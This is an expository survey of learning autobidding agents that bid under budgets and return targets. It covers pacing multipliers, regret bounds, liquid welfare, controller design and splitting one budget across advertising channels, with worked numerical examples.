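# Learning agents that bid with budgets: dynamics, efficiency, manipulation and collusion

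## Auctions, budgets and bidding agents: what the rest requires

A bidding agent, or autobidder, is software that chooses bids in auctions for an owner who states only goals and limits. The usual limit is a budget, the most the agent may spend over all the auctions it enters. The agent does not know what its rivals will bid or what will come up for sale, so it learns by bidding, observing whether it won and what it paid, and adjusting its next bids. Owners want to know how the agent can get the most out of a budget. Sellers, platforms and regulators worry about what happens to prices, and to who gets what, when most of the bidders in a market are learning programs.

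Most of the theory comes from online advertising, but budgets also matter when governments sell bonds, carbon allowances and radio spectrum to bidders with limited funds (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026, *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*).

### One advertiser's day

Suppose a shop that sells running shoes online budgets $200 a day for advertising. Whenever someone searches for trail shoes or opens a web page with room for an advertisement, a platform auctions the space. A typical advertiser takes part in many thousands of these auctions a day, according to *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022). If the shop enters 5,000, its budget rate ρ, the budget divided by the number of rounds T, is 4 cents per auction. If the spaces it wins cost 10 cents on average, the money runs out after 2,000 wins, so the shop has to give up at least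 3,000 auctions. It must also decide about the morning's auctions before seeing the evening's.

An advertiser has to predict even the value of a single ad space. If one viewer in ten clicks, one click in twenty leads to a sale, and a sale brings in $30, showing the ad once is worth 15 cents. Search advertisers typically pay only when someone clicks, according to *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), a decision by the CMA, Britain's competition regulator. The price per showing is therefore, on average, the price per click multiplied by the chance of a click.

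Platforms used to run a separate auction for every keyword and every ad impression, and advertisers set their own bids. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) describes how this became impractical as the number of auctions grew. Today an advertiser enters a goal, a budget and campaign dates, and an agent does the bidding. The agent may belong to the platform that runs the auction or to an outside firm.

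According to Google's undated sales page *Deliver better results with automated bidding*, more than 80% of its advertisers use automated bidding. Google has first-hand data but also a commercial interest in promoting the product, and because the figure counts advertisers, it doesn't show what share of spending the software controls. Gaitonde and colleagues, some of whom work at Microsoft, which runs a rival advertising platform, call adoption "near-universal" across mature platforms. The CMA found that over 200,000 firms in the UK spent more than £10 billion on Google search advertising in 2024.

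### Three auction formats

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. The generalized second-price auction sells several advertising slots on a page. The highest bidder gets the best slot, the next bidder gets the next slot, and so on, and each pays, per click, the bid of the bidder ranked just below.

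In a second-price auction, a bidder can do no better than bid its true value, whatever its rivals bid. Economists call such an auction truthful. Suppose the shoe shop values a slot at 10 and its only rival bids 6. If the shop bids 10, it wins, pays 6 and gains 4. A bid of 7 or 50 would have the same result, while a bid of 5 would lose the slot. If the rival bids 12 instead, the shop loses by bidding 10, but winning would mean paying 12 for something worth 10. The shop's bid affects whether it wins, but not the price it pays if it wins. Bidding 10 wins exactly when that price is below 10, so no other bid can do better.

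In the other two formats, bidding one's true value is not always the best strategy. In a first-price auction, a shop that bids 10 for a slot worth 10 gains nothing, so it must guess how much lower to bid. The generalized second-price auction resembles the second-price auction, but a bidder can still gain by bidding below its true value. If three bidders offer 10, 6 and 2 per click for two slots, the upper one drawing 100 clicks and the lower one 60, the top bidder, whose true value is 10, pays 6 per click and gains 400. By bidding 5, it would get the lower slot, pay 2 per click and gain 480.

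The difference matters in practice because the industry has moved toward first-price auctions, while many of the cleanest theorems still assume a truthful auction. Google switched its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and Twitter followed for mobile apps in 2020, according to the survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024).

### What a budget does to the best bid

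The shop now has a budget of 6 and enters three second-price auctions in a row. Each slot is worth 10 to it. The rival bids 6 in the first auction and 3 in each of the other two.

If the shop bids its true value, it wins the first slot for 6, gains 4 and has nothing left. If it bids 5 throughout, it loses the first slot but wins the other two for 3 each, gaining 14 for the same total spending. Truthful bidding is the best policy for each round on its own, but it does poorly over all three because money spent early is unavailable later.

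The remedy is to treat money as dearer than its face value. Let α stand for the gain that one more unit of budget would bring. Paying a price p then really costs p plus α·p, and a slot of value v is worth buying only if p is at most v/(1+α). That is also the right bid:

b = v / (1 + α)

In the example, α = 1 gives a bid of 5. The agent multiplies its value by 1/(1+α), the pacing multiplier, to get its bid. Aggarwal and colleagues show that in a truthful auction, an agent that knows the right α wins the same slots as a planner who saw all the prices beforehand. No agent knows α at the start of the day, so pacing algorithms estimate it from the spending so far. In a first-price auction, using one multiplier for all slots is generally not the best rule, because the best bid is no longer proportional to value. Much of the literature assumes a single multiplier anyway, including *Complexity of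 Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026), which calls this uniform bidding.

### What the agent is after

A utility maximizer, the standard bidder in economics, tries to maximize value minus payment, so it counts unspent money as gain. A value maximizer tries to get as much value as possible within its limits and places no value on leftover money. Aggarwal and colleagues write both objectives as value minus λ times payment, with λ = 1 for the utility maximizer and λ = 0 for the value maximizer.

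Besides the budget, the common limit is a return-on-spend constraint, which requires the value won to be at least τ times the money spent, where the owner sets τ. Advertisers know it as a target cost per sale or a target return on advertising spend. The constraint applies to the total, so an agent can buy some slots at a loss if its gains on others make up for it. Suppose two slots are each worth 10, at prices of 4 and 14, and the budget is ample. A utility maximizer buys only the first and gains 6. A value maximizer with τ = 1 buys both, because the total value of 20 covers the total spend of 18. Winning the second slot requires bidding above its value, so the value maximizer's multiplier is larger than 1, whereas a budget alone pushes a utility maximizer's multiplier below 1.

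*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives two reasons why many businesses want an agent that maximizes value rather than profit. Firms often fix an advertising budget first and then look for the widest reach it can buy. They can also check afterwards whether the agent delivered the promised results, whereas checking that it maximized profit would require knowing what other bids would have brought. *No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* (2025), a paper with a Google author, classes the "overwhelming majority" of advertisers who use such agents as value maximizers with a return constraint. The distinction matters because a guarantee for one kind of bidder can fail completely for the other. For first-price auctions in which each bidder applies a single multiplier, Kroll and colleagues prove a bound on the loss for utility maximizers with budgets and note that no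 finite bound exists for value maximizers with budgets.

### Regret and equilibrium

Regret measures how much better an agent would have done with the best fixed choice in hindsight. In the three-round example, the truthful shop gained 4 and a fixed multiplier of one half would have gained 14, so the shop's regret is 10. A no-regret agent is one whose average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Despite the name, its total regret may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than T. The usual goal is regret proportional to √T. Up to a constant, that means an average regret of a hundredth per auction over 10,000 auctions and a thousandth per auction over a million.

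Papers measure regret against different benchmarks. Gaitonde and colleagues compare their agent with the best fixed multiplier. In a truthful auction, this is the best that any strategy could achieve for a utility maximizer, but in a first-price auction it is a weaker benchmark. *No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* uses the best strategy of any form, so the two results are not directly comparable.

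When all bidders learn, each one's best choice depends on the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per bidder, such that nobody gains by changing its own while the rest stay put. Learning agents often fail to reach one, and theorists therefore work with a looser notion. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of bids from which no bidder gains by switching to one fixed alternative. In symbols, with **a** for the bids of all, u for utility and E for the average over the distribution,

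E[uᵢ(**a**)] ≥ E[uᵢ(aᵢ′, **a**₋ᵢ)]

for every bidder i and every alternative aᵢ′ it can afford, where **a**₋ᵢ stands for the others' bids. The words "can afford" are the addition for markets with budgets. In the version that Kroll and colleagues use, a bidder must stay within its budget on average over the distribution, which is milder than the hard stop that platforms usually apply.

Coarse correlated equilibria matter here because if every bidder follows a no-regret algorithm, the distribution of their joint bids over time approaches the set of these equilibria. The bids themselves need not settle, and the result does not single out one equilibrium from the set, which can be very wide. For example, two bidders might both value a slot at 10 and meet in a second-price auction every day. On odd days the first bids 10 and the second bids 0, and on even days they swap. The winner pays nothing,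 so each gains 5 a day on average. Neither could do better with a fixed bid, since even bidding 10 every day would win for free half the time and gain nothing otherwise, which also averages 5. The alternation is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium in which neither bidder has regret and the seller earns zero. Both bidding 10 every day is also an equilibrium, but the seller then earns 10 a day.

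### Liquid welfare

Economists usually measure how well a market works by adding up the value each bidder gets from what it wins. This measure works poorly when bidders have budgets. Suppose two bidders compete for one item in a second-price auction. The first values it at 10 but has a budget of 2, and the second values it at 6 and has a budget of 6. The first can bid only 2, so the second wins and pays 2. By the usual measure, the market has lost 4 of a possible 10. If the first bidder valued the item at 1,000, the measured loss would rise to 994, even though the bids and the outcome would be the same. A bidder who valued the item at only 2 would also bid 2, so an auction that relies on payments cannot distinguish that bidder from one with a high value and a budget of 2.

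Liquid welfare, a measure that Dobzinski and Paes Leme introduced in 2014, caps each bidder's contribution at its budget. It is the sum over bidders of the smaller of the value won and the budget:

LW = Σᵢ min(Bᵢ, Vᵢ)

where Bᵢ is the budget of bidder i and Vᵢ the value it won. With a return target, Vᵢ/τᵢ takes the place of Vᵢ.

| Who gets the item | Ordinary sum of values | Liquid welfare |
|---|---|---|
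| First bidder (value 10, budget 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Second bidder (value 6, budget 6) | 6 | 6 |
| One fifth to the first, the rest to the second | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The last row applies if the item is divisible, as a day's advertising space roughly is. The first bidder should then get a share whose value to it equals its budget, and the second should get the rest. Liquid welfare is also the most that a seller with full knowledge of the bidders could collect, so revenue never exceeds it. In the auction above, revenue was 2 and liquid welfare was 6. When budgets are unlimited, liquid welfare equals the ordinary sum of values. Efficiency bounds use liquid welfare to define the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium or learning outcome.

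The measure gives little weight to a bidder with a small budget, however badly that bidder needs the item. This may be tolerable among advertisers, but it is harder to accept where budgets do not reflect what the parties could reasonably pay.

### Whose budget it is

In the standard case, rival bidders have private budgets. The shoe shop and its competitors each spend their own money and cannot see one another's limits. The seller keeps the proceeds.

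The problem changes when several agents share one budget. The shop might run one agent for search and another for video, both paid from the same $200. Google's Performance Max, for example, spreads a single campaign's spending across all of Google's advertising channels, as the CMA describes. Money that one agent spends is no longer available to the other. If both bid for the same space, they drive up the price the shop pays, so holding one back is ordinary good management.

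A third case has no real outside seller. Researchers who share a computing cluster may each receive 1,000 credits a month and bid them for machine time. Credits buy nothing else, so a user whose credits expire has good reason to act as a value maximizer. The operator gains nothing from high prices and wants the machines to go where they do the most good. Liquid welfare is a doubtful guide here because the operator sets the credit budgets, so they don't measure users' ability to pay.

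*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate in settings such as markets, in which cooperation is unwelcome.

Bidders who cooperate do so at the seller's expense. If two bidders value a slot at 10 and 6, a second-price auction brings the seller 6. If the weaker bidder lowers its bid to 1, the stronger one still wins but pays 5 less, and it can return the favor in a later auction. The same bidder gets the slot, so neither the sum of values nor liquid welfare necessarily falls. Revenue does fall, but it also falls when a bidder is short of money, as with the bidder who valued the item at 10 and could offer only 2. Bid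 suppression means bids or revenue below the competitive benchmark, whatever the cause. Tacit collusion is the narrower case in which bidders jointly gain by keeping prices away from competitive levels, without any communication or agreement.

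## Building an agent that spends its budget over time

An agent that bids v/(1+α) has to learn α, the gain from one more unit of budget, while bidding. Most later work starts from adaptive pacing, the method given in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (Balseiro and Gur, 2019). After each auction, the agent adjusts its bids according to its spending so far. The derivation is short and also shows where the method is no longer correct.

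### The price of money

Suppose for a moment that the agent knows the value vₜ and the price pₜ of every slot in advance. It sets xₜ = 1 for each slot it buys and xₜ = 0 for each slot it passes up, and solves

maximize Σ xₜ(vₜ − pₜ) subject to Σ xₜpₜ ≤ ρT

The budget ties all the rounds together. A Lagrange multiplier unties them. Instead of forbidding overspending, charge the agent a fee of μ on every unit of money it spends, and credit it with μ for every unit of budget it holds. The sum becomes

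Σ [ xₜ(vₜ − (1+μ)pₜ) + μρ ]

and each round now stands alone. The agent should buy whenever the price is at most vₜ/(1+μ). This is the earlier bidding rule, with μ, the letter that much of the learning literature uses, in place of α.

What remains is to find μ. An agent that stays within its budget gets back at least as much in credits as it pays in fees, so for any μ of zero or more, the best value of this sum is a ceiling on what the agent could really earn. The right μ makes the ceiling as low as possible. When μ rises slightly, round t's term rises at the rate ρ − zₜ, where zₜ is the agent's payment in that round. Moving μ against that slope lowers the ceiling:

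μₜ₊₁ = max(0, μₜ − ε(ρ − zₜ))

Here ε is the step size. When the agent pays more than ρ in a round, μ rises and the next bid falls. When it pays less than ρ, or loses and pays nothing, μ falls and the next bid rises. The update uses only the agent's own payment, not rivals' bids or any forecast of values. The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues prints the update with the sign reversed, so an agent using that version would raise its bids after every overspend.

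### A controller worked by hand

A simpler rule adjusts the pacing multiplier itself. The agent bids λ times its value and then sets

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ρ − payment)

with step size η. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, identify this as the proportional part of a PID controller, a standard feedback device in engineering that corrects an error in proportion to its size. Their bidders are value maximizers, so λ may rise above 1. For a utility maximizer, one would cap it there.

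This example uses a second-price auction over six rounds, with values of at most 1, a budget of 1.80 (so ρ = 0.30), a starting λ of 0.30 and a step size of η = 0.5. That step size is far too large for real use, but it makes the changes in λ easy to see.

| Round | λ | Value | Bid | Rival's bid | Payment | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
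| 3 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The agent wins three slots worth 2.6 in total and pays 1.30. Adding up the six updates gives a useful identity:

total payment = ρT + (first λ − last λ)/η

In the example, that is 1.80 + (0.30 − 0.55)/0.5 = 1.30. The agent can therefore overspend only if λ ends below its starting value, which never happens if λ starts at or below ρ. The payment is at most the bid, and the bid is at most λ because values don't exceed 1. The next λ is therefore at least λ + η(ρ − λ), which lies between λ and ρ for any η below 1. So if λ and ρ are both at least the starting value, the next λ is too. Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions*, proved this for an agent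 that values all slots equally and adjusts its bid directly. The argument holds in first-price and second-price auctions, whatever the rivals do.

If the agent had started at λ = 1, it would have won all six rounds and owed 2.50, which is 0.70 more than it had. A real platform would have stopped it in round 5.

The safe start made the controller miss round 1, though, because λ was still climbing. A fixed multiplier of 0.7 would have won rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6, worth 3.6 in total, for 1.70. Missing round 1 is a large loss over six rounds, but a slow start matters much less over thousands.

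### Guarantees in a stable market

The strongest results assume that each round's value and rival bids come from one unknown distribution, independently of earlier rounds. Under this assumption, adaptive pacing for a utility maximizer in second-price auctions has regret of order √T over T rounds against the best bidding policy of any form. No algorithm can improve on √T in the worst case. Balseiro and Gur's proof needed restrictive assumptions about the distribution, but according to Aggarwal and colleagues, later work removed them.

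Gaitonde and colleagues extend the μ rule to a wider class of auctions that includes first-price and generalized second-price auctions. In this class, anything extra that a bidder wins by raising its bid must cost at least the old bid per unit. Their regret bound over T auctions is of order T^(3/4). It also requires that the agent's expected payment change smoothly with μ and that bidding full value cost at least some minimum amount per round on average. Ignoring constants, regret of order T^(3/4) over 10,000 auctions is ten times as large as regret of order √T.

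The rate is weaker because the proof bounds spending errors indirectly. In a second-price auction, each update is a descent step on the ceiling derived above, which is tied directly to the agent's gain. In other formats, it is a descent step on an artificial function of μ, used only because its minimum is where expected spending equals ρ. By standard theory, the total excess above that minimum is of order √T. But an excess of h in one round allows a spending error of order √h, and over T rounds these errors can add up to √(T·√T), or T^(3/4).

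The benchmark is also weaker. It is the fixed multiplier that spends exactly ρ per round on average, or a multiplier of 1 if even full-value bids spend less. This is close to the best fixed multiplier for a value maximizer that isn't allowed to bid above value. But for a utility maximizer with an ample budget in a first-price auction, the benchmark bids full value every time and gains nothing, because the winner pays its bid. Low regret against it then doesn't show that the agent bids well.

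In practice, regret seems to grow more slowly than T^(3/4). Gaitonde and colleagues replayed about 2.4 million auctions from one week in April 2022 on Microsoft's Bing platform, with many campaigns running the μ rule at once. Regret grew roughly as T^0.57 to T^0.58 in second-price auctions and as T^0.54 in first-price auctions. The bidders were simulated, and the researchers had tuned the step sizes on the same kind of data, so results for a new campaign may not match these figures.

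### Spend or save

Markets can change while an agent is spending its budget. Suppose an agent has 100 to spend over 200 auctions. In each of the first 100, a slot costs 1 and is worth 2. In the last 100, either the slots are worthless or each costs 1 and is worth 5. The agent cannot tell from the first 100 auctions which will happen.

If the agent spends everything early, it gains 100, which is the best possible result in the first case but 300 short of the best in the second. If it saves everything, it gains 400 in the second case and nothing in the first. If it spends a quarter of its budget early, it falls 75 short of the best result in either case, and any other split does worse in one of them. With ten times as many auctions and ten times the budget, the shortfall is 750. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T, so average regret never goes to zero. This happens even though the benchmark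 is undemanding, since a single fixed multiplier achieves the best result in each case (0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second).

This spend-or-save dilemma arises well beyond auctions, and the general problem is called "bandits with knapsacks". A learner with a limited resource repeatedly picks an action, sees only that action's reward and how much of the resource it used, and must stop when the resource runs out. *Learning to Bid in Discriminatory Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Golrezaei and Sahoo, 2026) summarizes what is known. In a stable environment, regret of order √T is possible. Against an adversary who chooses the sequence, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret vanishes, so theorists instead use a competitive ratio, the best result in hindsight divided by the agent's result. Without further assumptions, that ratio must grow at least logarithmically in T, but a constant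 ratio is possible if the budget grows in proportion to T.

For second-price auctions, Balseiro and Gur showed that adaptive pacing achieves a ratio of the largest possible value divided by ρ, and that no algorithm can guarantee a better one. With values scaled to at most 1, this ratio is T/B, where B is the budget. The shoe shop values each showing at 15 cents and has a budget of 4 cents per auction, so its ratio is 3.75 and it is guaranteed only about 27% of the best result in hindsight. This guarantee covers even the worst possible sequence, and ordinary bad luck does less harm. In the 200-auction example, the guaranteed ratio is 10, but an agent that spread its money evenly would gain 50 of a possible 100 in one case and 250 of 400 in the other.

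Gaitonde and colleagues avoid the impossibility by changing the benchmark. They compare the agent with a sequence of multipliers that spends ρ in expectation in every round, and prove that average regret vanishes as long as the ideal multiplier doesn't move too much in total. An abrupt change in the market counts only once toward that total. But a benchmark that spends evenly does not resolve the dilemma, as they acknowledge. The even spender that gained 250 out of 400 would have no regret by this measure.

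### Setting the target and the step

A forecast helps the owner more than a change of benchmark does. If the shoe shop knows that evening searches lead to more sales, its agent shouldn't aim at 4 cents per auction all day. In *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample*, Balseiro, Kumar and colleagues describe the common practice of learning from past data how much to spend at each time of day, then running a controller that tracks this plan. They find that, for second-price auctions, one past sample can be enough to achieve regret of order √T.

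Even a constant target requires a forecast, because ρ depends on T, the number of auctions in the day, which nobody knows in the morning. In *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, a book for engineers, Chen (2025) recomputes the target during the day by dividing the remaining money by the predicted number of remaining auctions. If the shop has spent $110 after 2,000 of its 5,000 auctions, the target drops from 4 cents to 3.

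A larger step size ε gets the agent to a good μ sooner but makes it overshoot more. In the regret bound of Gaitonde and colleagues, the first effect shrinks one term and the second increases another, and in a stable market the two terms balance at ε = 1/√T. If the market drifts and the builder knows roughly how much, a larger step is better. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos recommend a step smaller than 1/√T, of order T^(−2/3), for their bound on what a rival can gain by exploiting the controller. For 5,000 auctions, 1/√T is about 0.014 and T^(−2/3) is about 0.003.

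Neither number can be used directly as a setting, because the formulas leave out constants that depend on units. If an agent records payments in cents instead of dollars, each gap between spending and target becomes a hundred times larger. The Bing simulations used a step equal to a constant divided by the square root of each campaign's number of auctions, with the constant found by trial and error.

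The same simulations tested an older rule that raises or lowers the multiplier by a fixed percentage, depending only on whether the last payment was above or below target. Its regret grew as T^0.68 to T^0.69, clearly faster than the μ rule's, possibly because it ignores how far the payment was from the target.

### When the winner pays its own bid

In a first-price auction, using a single multiplier for every bid can be costly. Suppose the rival always bids 3, and the agent values some slots at 4 and others at 10. The agent should bid just above 3 on both. With a multiplier of 0.31, it bids 3.1 on the slots worth 10 and wins them, but loses the slots worth 4. A multiplier of 0.8 wins both, but the agent then pays 8 for each slot worth 10, when a bid just above 3 would have won it.

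The price of money still works, but the agent needs a second component that learns what it takes to win. If G(b) is the chance that a bid of b wins, the agent should choose b to maximize

(v − (1+μ)b) · G(b)

and keep updating μ by the gap between payment and ρ. How well this can work depends on what the platform reveals. *No-regret Learning in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2022) achieves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the agent sees the highest rival bid after every auction, and T^(7/12) if it sees that bid only in some rounds. Wang and co-authors later reached √T even when the agent sees the rival bid only after losing, according to Aggarwal and colleagues. With a return-on-spend limit added and only the agent's own result to learn from, regret of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable against a benchmark that allows any smooth rule from values to bids.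 A builder choosing between platforms should therefore ask about feedback as well as price.

A discriminatory, or pay-as-bid, auction sells many identical units at once. Each bidder submits a separate bid for each unit it might want, the highest bids win, and each winner pays what it bid for each unit it wins. Governments sell bonds this way, and some electricity markets use the format too. With one unit on sale, it is a first-price auction. Choosing bids is difficult because the number of possible combinations of bids grows exponentially with M, the number of units the bidder may want.

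Golrezaei and Sahoo solve this by treating a list of bids as a route through a network. Each leg adds the bid for one more unit, and the more that bid would gain, the shorter the leg. The total gain is the sum of the gains from each unit, so the best list of bids is the shortest route. A computer can find it quickly, even though there are too many lists to check one by one. The budget enters through μ, which adjusts the length of each leg to penalize spending more heavily, and the agent updates μ by gradient descent as before.

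The agent may bid more than a unit is worth to it, as long as its bids on the first k units never sum to more than its values for those units, for any k. Suppose a bidder values two units at 0.9 and 0.3, and its rivals bid 0.5 on each. Bids of 0.6 and 0.6 satisfy the rule and win both units for 1.2, which equals their total value. If each bid were instead capped at that unit's value, the second bid could be at most 0.3 and would lose. For a value maximizer, this stricter cap can reduce the value it wins by a factor that grows with M.

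Rivals in this model may bid adversarially, so the guarantee has the same form as the competitive ratio above. The agent gets at least a fraction ρ of the best result in hindsight, minus a term whose average per round goes to zero, where ρ is now the budget per unit per round. This guarantee is weak when ρ is small. The contribution is a way for a budgeted agent to compute its bids in this format, since earlier work on budgets had mostly dealt with single items.

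### Adding a return target

Many owners also set a return-on-spend constraint with a target τ. The derivation carries over with a second price. Let μ_B be the price of budget and μ_R the price of falling short on return. A value maximizer in a second-price auction should then buy a slot when v + μ_R(v − τp) − μ_B·p is at least zero, which gives the bid

b = v · (1 + μ_R) / (μ_B + τ·μ_R)

In the earlier example of two slots worth 10 each at prices of 4 and 14, τ is 1 and the budget is ample, so μ_B = 0. With μ_R = 2, the agent bids 15 and wins both. The agent updates μ_B and μ_R separately, raising μ_B when the payment exceeds ρ and μ_R when τ times the payment exceeds the value won.

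Gradient methods of this kind can miss the return target along the way. Aggarwal and colleagues report an algorithm by Feng and co-authors that has regret of order √T but may miss the target by a total of order √T·log T. They also report a refined version that always meets it. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) gives a gradient-based algorithm that always meets both the budget and the return target and has vanishing regret. This algorithm learns only from the agent's own results and works in first-price auctions, second-price auctions and any format with a price between the two. Without a return target, it reduces to the μ rule.

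Large platforms sometimes run budget control and return control as separate services. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, Balseiro and co-authors found that running one after the other without coordination can perform badly and break the limits, but that a small amount of coordination performs nearly as well as a joint design.

Chen describes a cruder method for advertisers who cap their average cost per click. With a budget of $1,000 and a cap of $2, the campaign needs 500 clicks. If it has bought 250 clicks for $400, it has $600 left for the other 250, so the agent may bid up to $2.40 per click. It submits the lower of this figure and the bid from its budget controller. The method is conservative in a second-price auction, where the agent usually pays less than it bids.

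### How failure shows

An agent that runs out of budget early is easy to spot because it stops bidding while auctions continue. The usual causes are a high opening bid, a step too small to correct it, or more traffic than forecast. The standard μ rule contributes to the problem because it starts at μ = 0, where the agent bids its full value. Gaitonde and colleagues bound how early the agent can run out. With values up to 1, ρ = 0.3 and a step of 1/√T, it stops at most about 780 rounds early out of 10,000. Halving the step nearly doubles that bound.

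Unspent budget is harder to interpret. If a utility maximizer ends the day with money left and μ at zero, nothing is wrong, because it was bidding full value and the remaining slots cost more than they were worth. If μ is well above zero, the agent held back money it could have used, probably because it adjusted too slowly or expected more auctions than came. A binding return limit can also leave money unspent, and then the owner has to choose between keeping the return target and buying more volume.

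An agent can spend exactly its budget and still waste money because its bids oscillate. Suppose λ swings between 0.6 and 0.75 from one round to the next. For slots worth 1, the agent then pays 0.7 in one round and refuses a price of 0.65 in the next, when buying the second slot instead of the first would have saved 0.05. Smaller steps reduce the swing, but Chen points out that no fixed step suits every market. Raising a bid that is below most rival bids barely changes spending, but the same increase can raise spending sharply once the bid reaches the level where rival bids cluster. Delayed spending reports make the problem worse, as does a second controller that adjusts the same bid to control cost.

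Chen's alternative is model predictive control. The agent uses recent data to fit a curve of spending against bids, then chooses the bid that should produce the target spending. It repeats this at every interval. This lets the agent anticipate the jump instead of reacting to it, but only if the curve is accurate. Each update also takes more computation. Chen suggests keeping the simple controller running as a fallback.

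## Dividing one budget, or one resource, among several agents

If the shoe shop runs one agent for search and another for video on the same $200 daily budget, it has to decide how much each may spend and how each should pace its bids. An operator who lets users bid credits for a shared machine has the related problem of giving each user a fair share.

### The last dollar in each channel

Suppose the first dollar the shop spends on search brings in $5 of sales, and each further dollar brings in 3 cents less than the one before. In video, the first dollar brings in $3, and each further dollar brings in 1 cent less than the one before. Three ways to split the $200 compare as follows.

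| Search budget | Video budget | Sales from last dollar, search | Sales from last dollar, video | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $50 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $550 |
| $100 | $100 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $600 |
| $50 | $150 | $3.50 | $1.50 | $550 |

The even split is best here because the last dollar earns the same in both channels. With any other split, the shop would gain by moving a dollar to the channel where the last dollar earns more. *DARA* (2026), a paper on advertising budgets, proves this rule for a budget spread over several periods, and the proof also applies to channels. The proof assumes that returns diminish as spending grows. A channel whose first dollar earns less than the last dollar elsewhere should get nothing.

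Average returns can mislead the owner. At the even split, search brings in an average of $3.50 per dollar and video $2.50, so an owner who compares averages would move money into search. But moving $50 from video to search would reduce the shop's sales by $50.

*HOB* (2025) extends the rule to channels with different auction formats. The extra spending needed for one more unit of value should be the same in every channel, even if the bids differ. An agent that raises its bid from $1.00 to $1.10 in second-price auctions pays between those two amounts for each additional slot. In first-price auctions, it also pays more for the slots it was already winning. If the higher bid wins 110 slots there instead of 100, spending rises from $100 to $121, or $2.10 for each extra slot.

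Instead of splitting the $200, the shop could also let both agents draw on it as auctions arrive. In second-price auctions this works if both agents use the same price of money μ, because they then stop buying at the same return. It fails if each follows its own rule. Suppose the video auctions come first, and the video agent buys as long as a dollar brings in at least $1.50. It spends $150, leaving $50 for the search agent, which runs out of money when its next dollar would have brought in almost $3.50.

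*Hierarchical Multi-agent Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Cross-channel Bidding* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem on Meituan, a large Chinese platform for food delivery and travel. Advertisers there can use one daily budget for several channels, which bid in the order they receive requests. While much of the budget remains, advertisers often bid too much, particularly for recommendation and brand ads, which appear without any action by the user. This may leave too little for search ads later in the day.

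### When the owner controls only the settings

An advertiser that buys from both Google and Meta can't choose its bids in individual auctions. It can give each channel a budget, a return target or both, and the channel's own agent then bids for it. *Multi-channel Autobidding with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Deng, Golrezaei and colleagues, 2023) compares what these settings achieve with the best result the advertiser could get if it controlled every purchase, subject to a total budget and an overall return target. The advertiser can reach that result by setting only the right budget for each channel, but setting only return targets can lead to an arbitrarily worse one.

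Their counterexample has two channels and an advertiser with an unlimited budget who wants total value to at least equal total spending. With one choice of numbers, the first channel offers a slot worth 1 for free. The second offers a slot worth 99 at a price of 100, and another worth 198 at a price of 200. The best plan is to take the free slot and the one that costs 100, which makes total value and total spending both 100.

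A budget of 100 for the second channel produces this plan, but no return target does, because both of the channel's slots return 0.99 per unit spent. If the target is 0.99 or lower, the channel buys both slots, and the total value of 298 is less than the 300 spent. If the target is higher, it buys neither, and the advertiser gets a value of 1 instead of 100.

The result assumes that each channel's agent buys the best selection its settings allow, and that the advertiser's limits need to hold only on average. The advertiser also has to find the right budgets, and for this Deng and colleagues further assume that each channel spends whatever budget it gets, always has something on sale whose return exceeds the overall target, and draws its values and prices from the same distribution in every period.

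Their algorithm works in periods, such as an hour or a day. In each period, the advertiser picks a budget for each channel from a grid of levels, then sees only the channel's total value and spending. For each level, the algorithm takes the average value so far and adds a bonus that shrinks as the level is tried more often, so that one bad period doesn't rule it out. It then subtracts a charge for spending, based on prices for budget and return that it updates much as a single bidding agent does, and picks the level with the highest score. If the advertiser comes too close to breaking a limit irreversibly, the algorithm switches to small, safe budgets for the remaining periods.

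After T periods, the average of the chosen budgets yields a value within order T^(−1/3) of the best achievable. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many periods. Hourly periods supply data faster than daily ones, but the proof assumes that all periods are alike, and conditions vary with the hour. In simulations, performance declined gradually when the channels bid less than optimally.

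### Learning the split and the bids together

For Meituan, He and colleagues built a hierarchical system that learns to make both decisions. Once a day, a planner divides each advertiser's budget among the channels in a way that should bring many clicks without exceeding the advertiser's target cost per click. The planner is a diffusion model, a type of generative network best known for producing images. Within each channel, a separate agent bids on each request. The agents are trained by reinforcement learning on past bidding logs, so they don't have to experiment with advertisers' money. During training, a shared value function scores their actions by the combined results of all channels.

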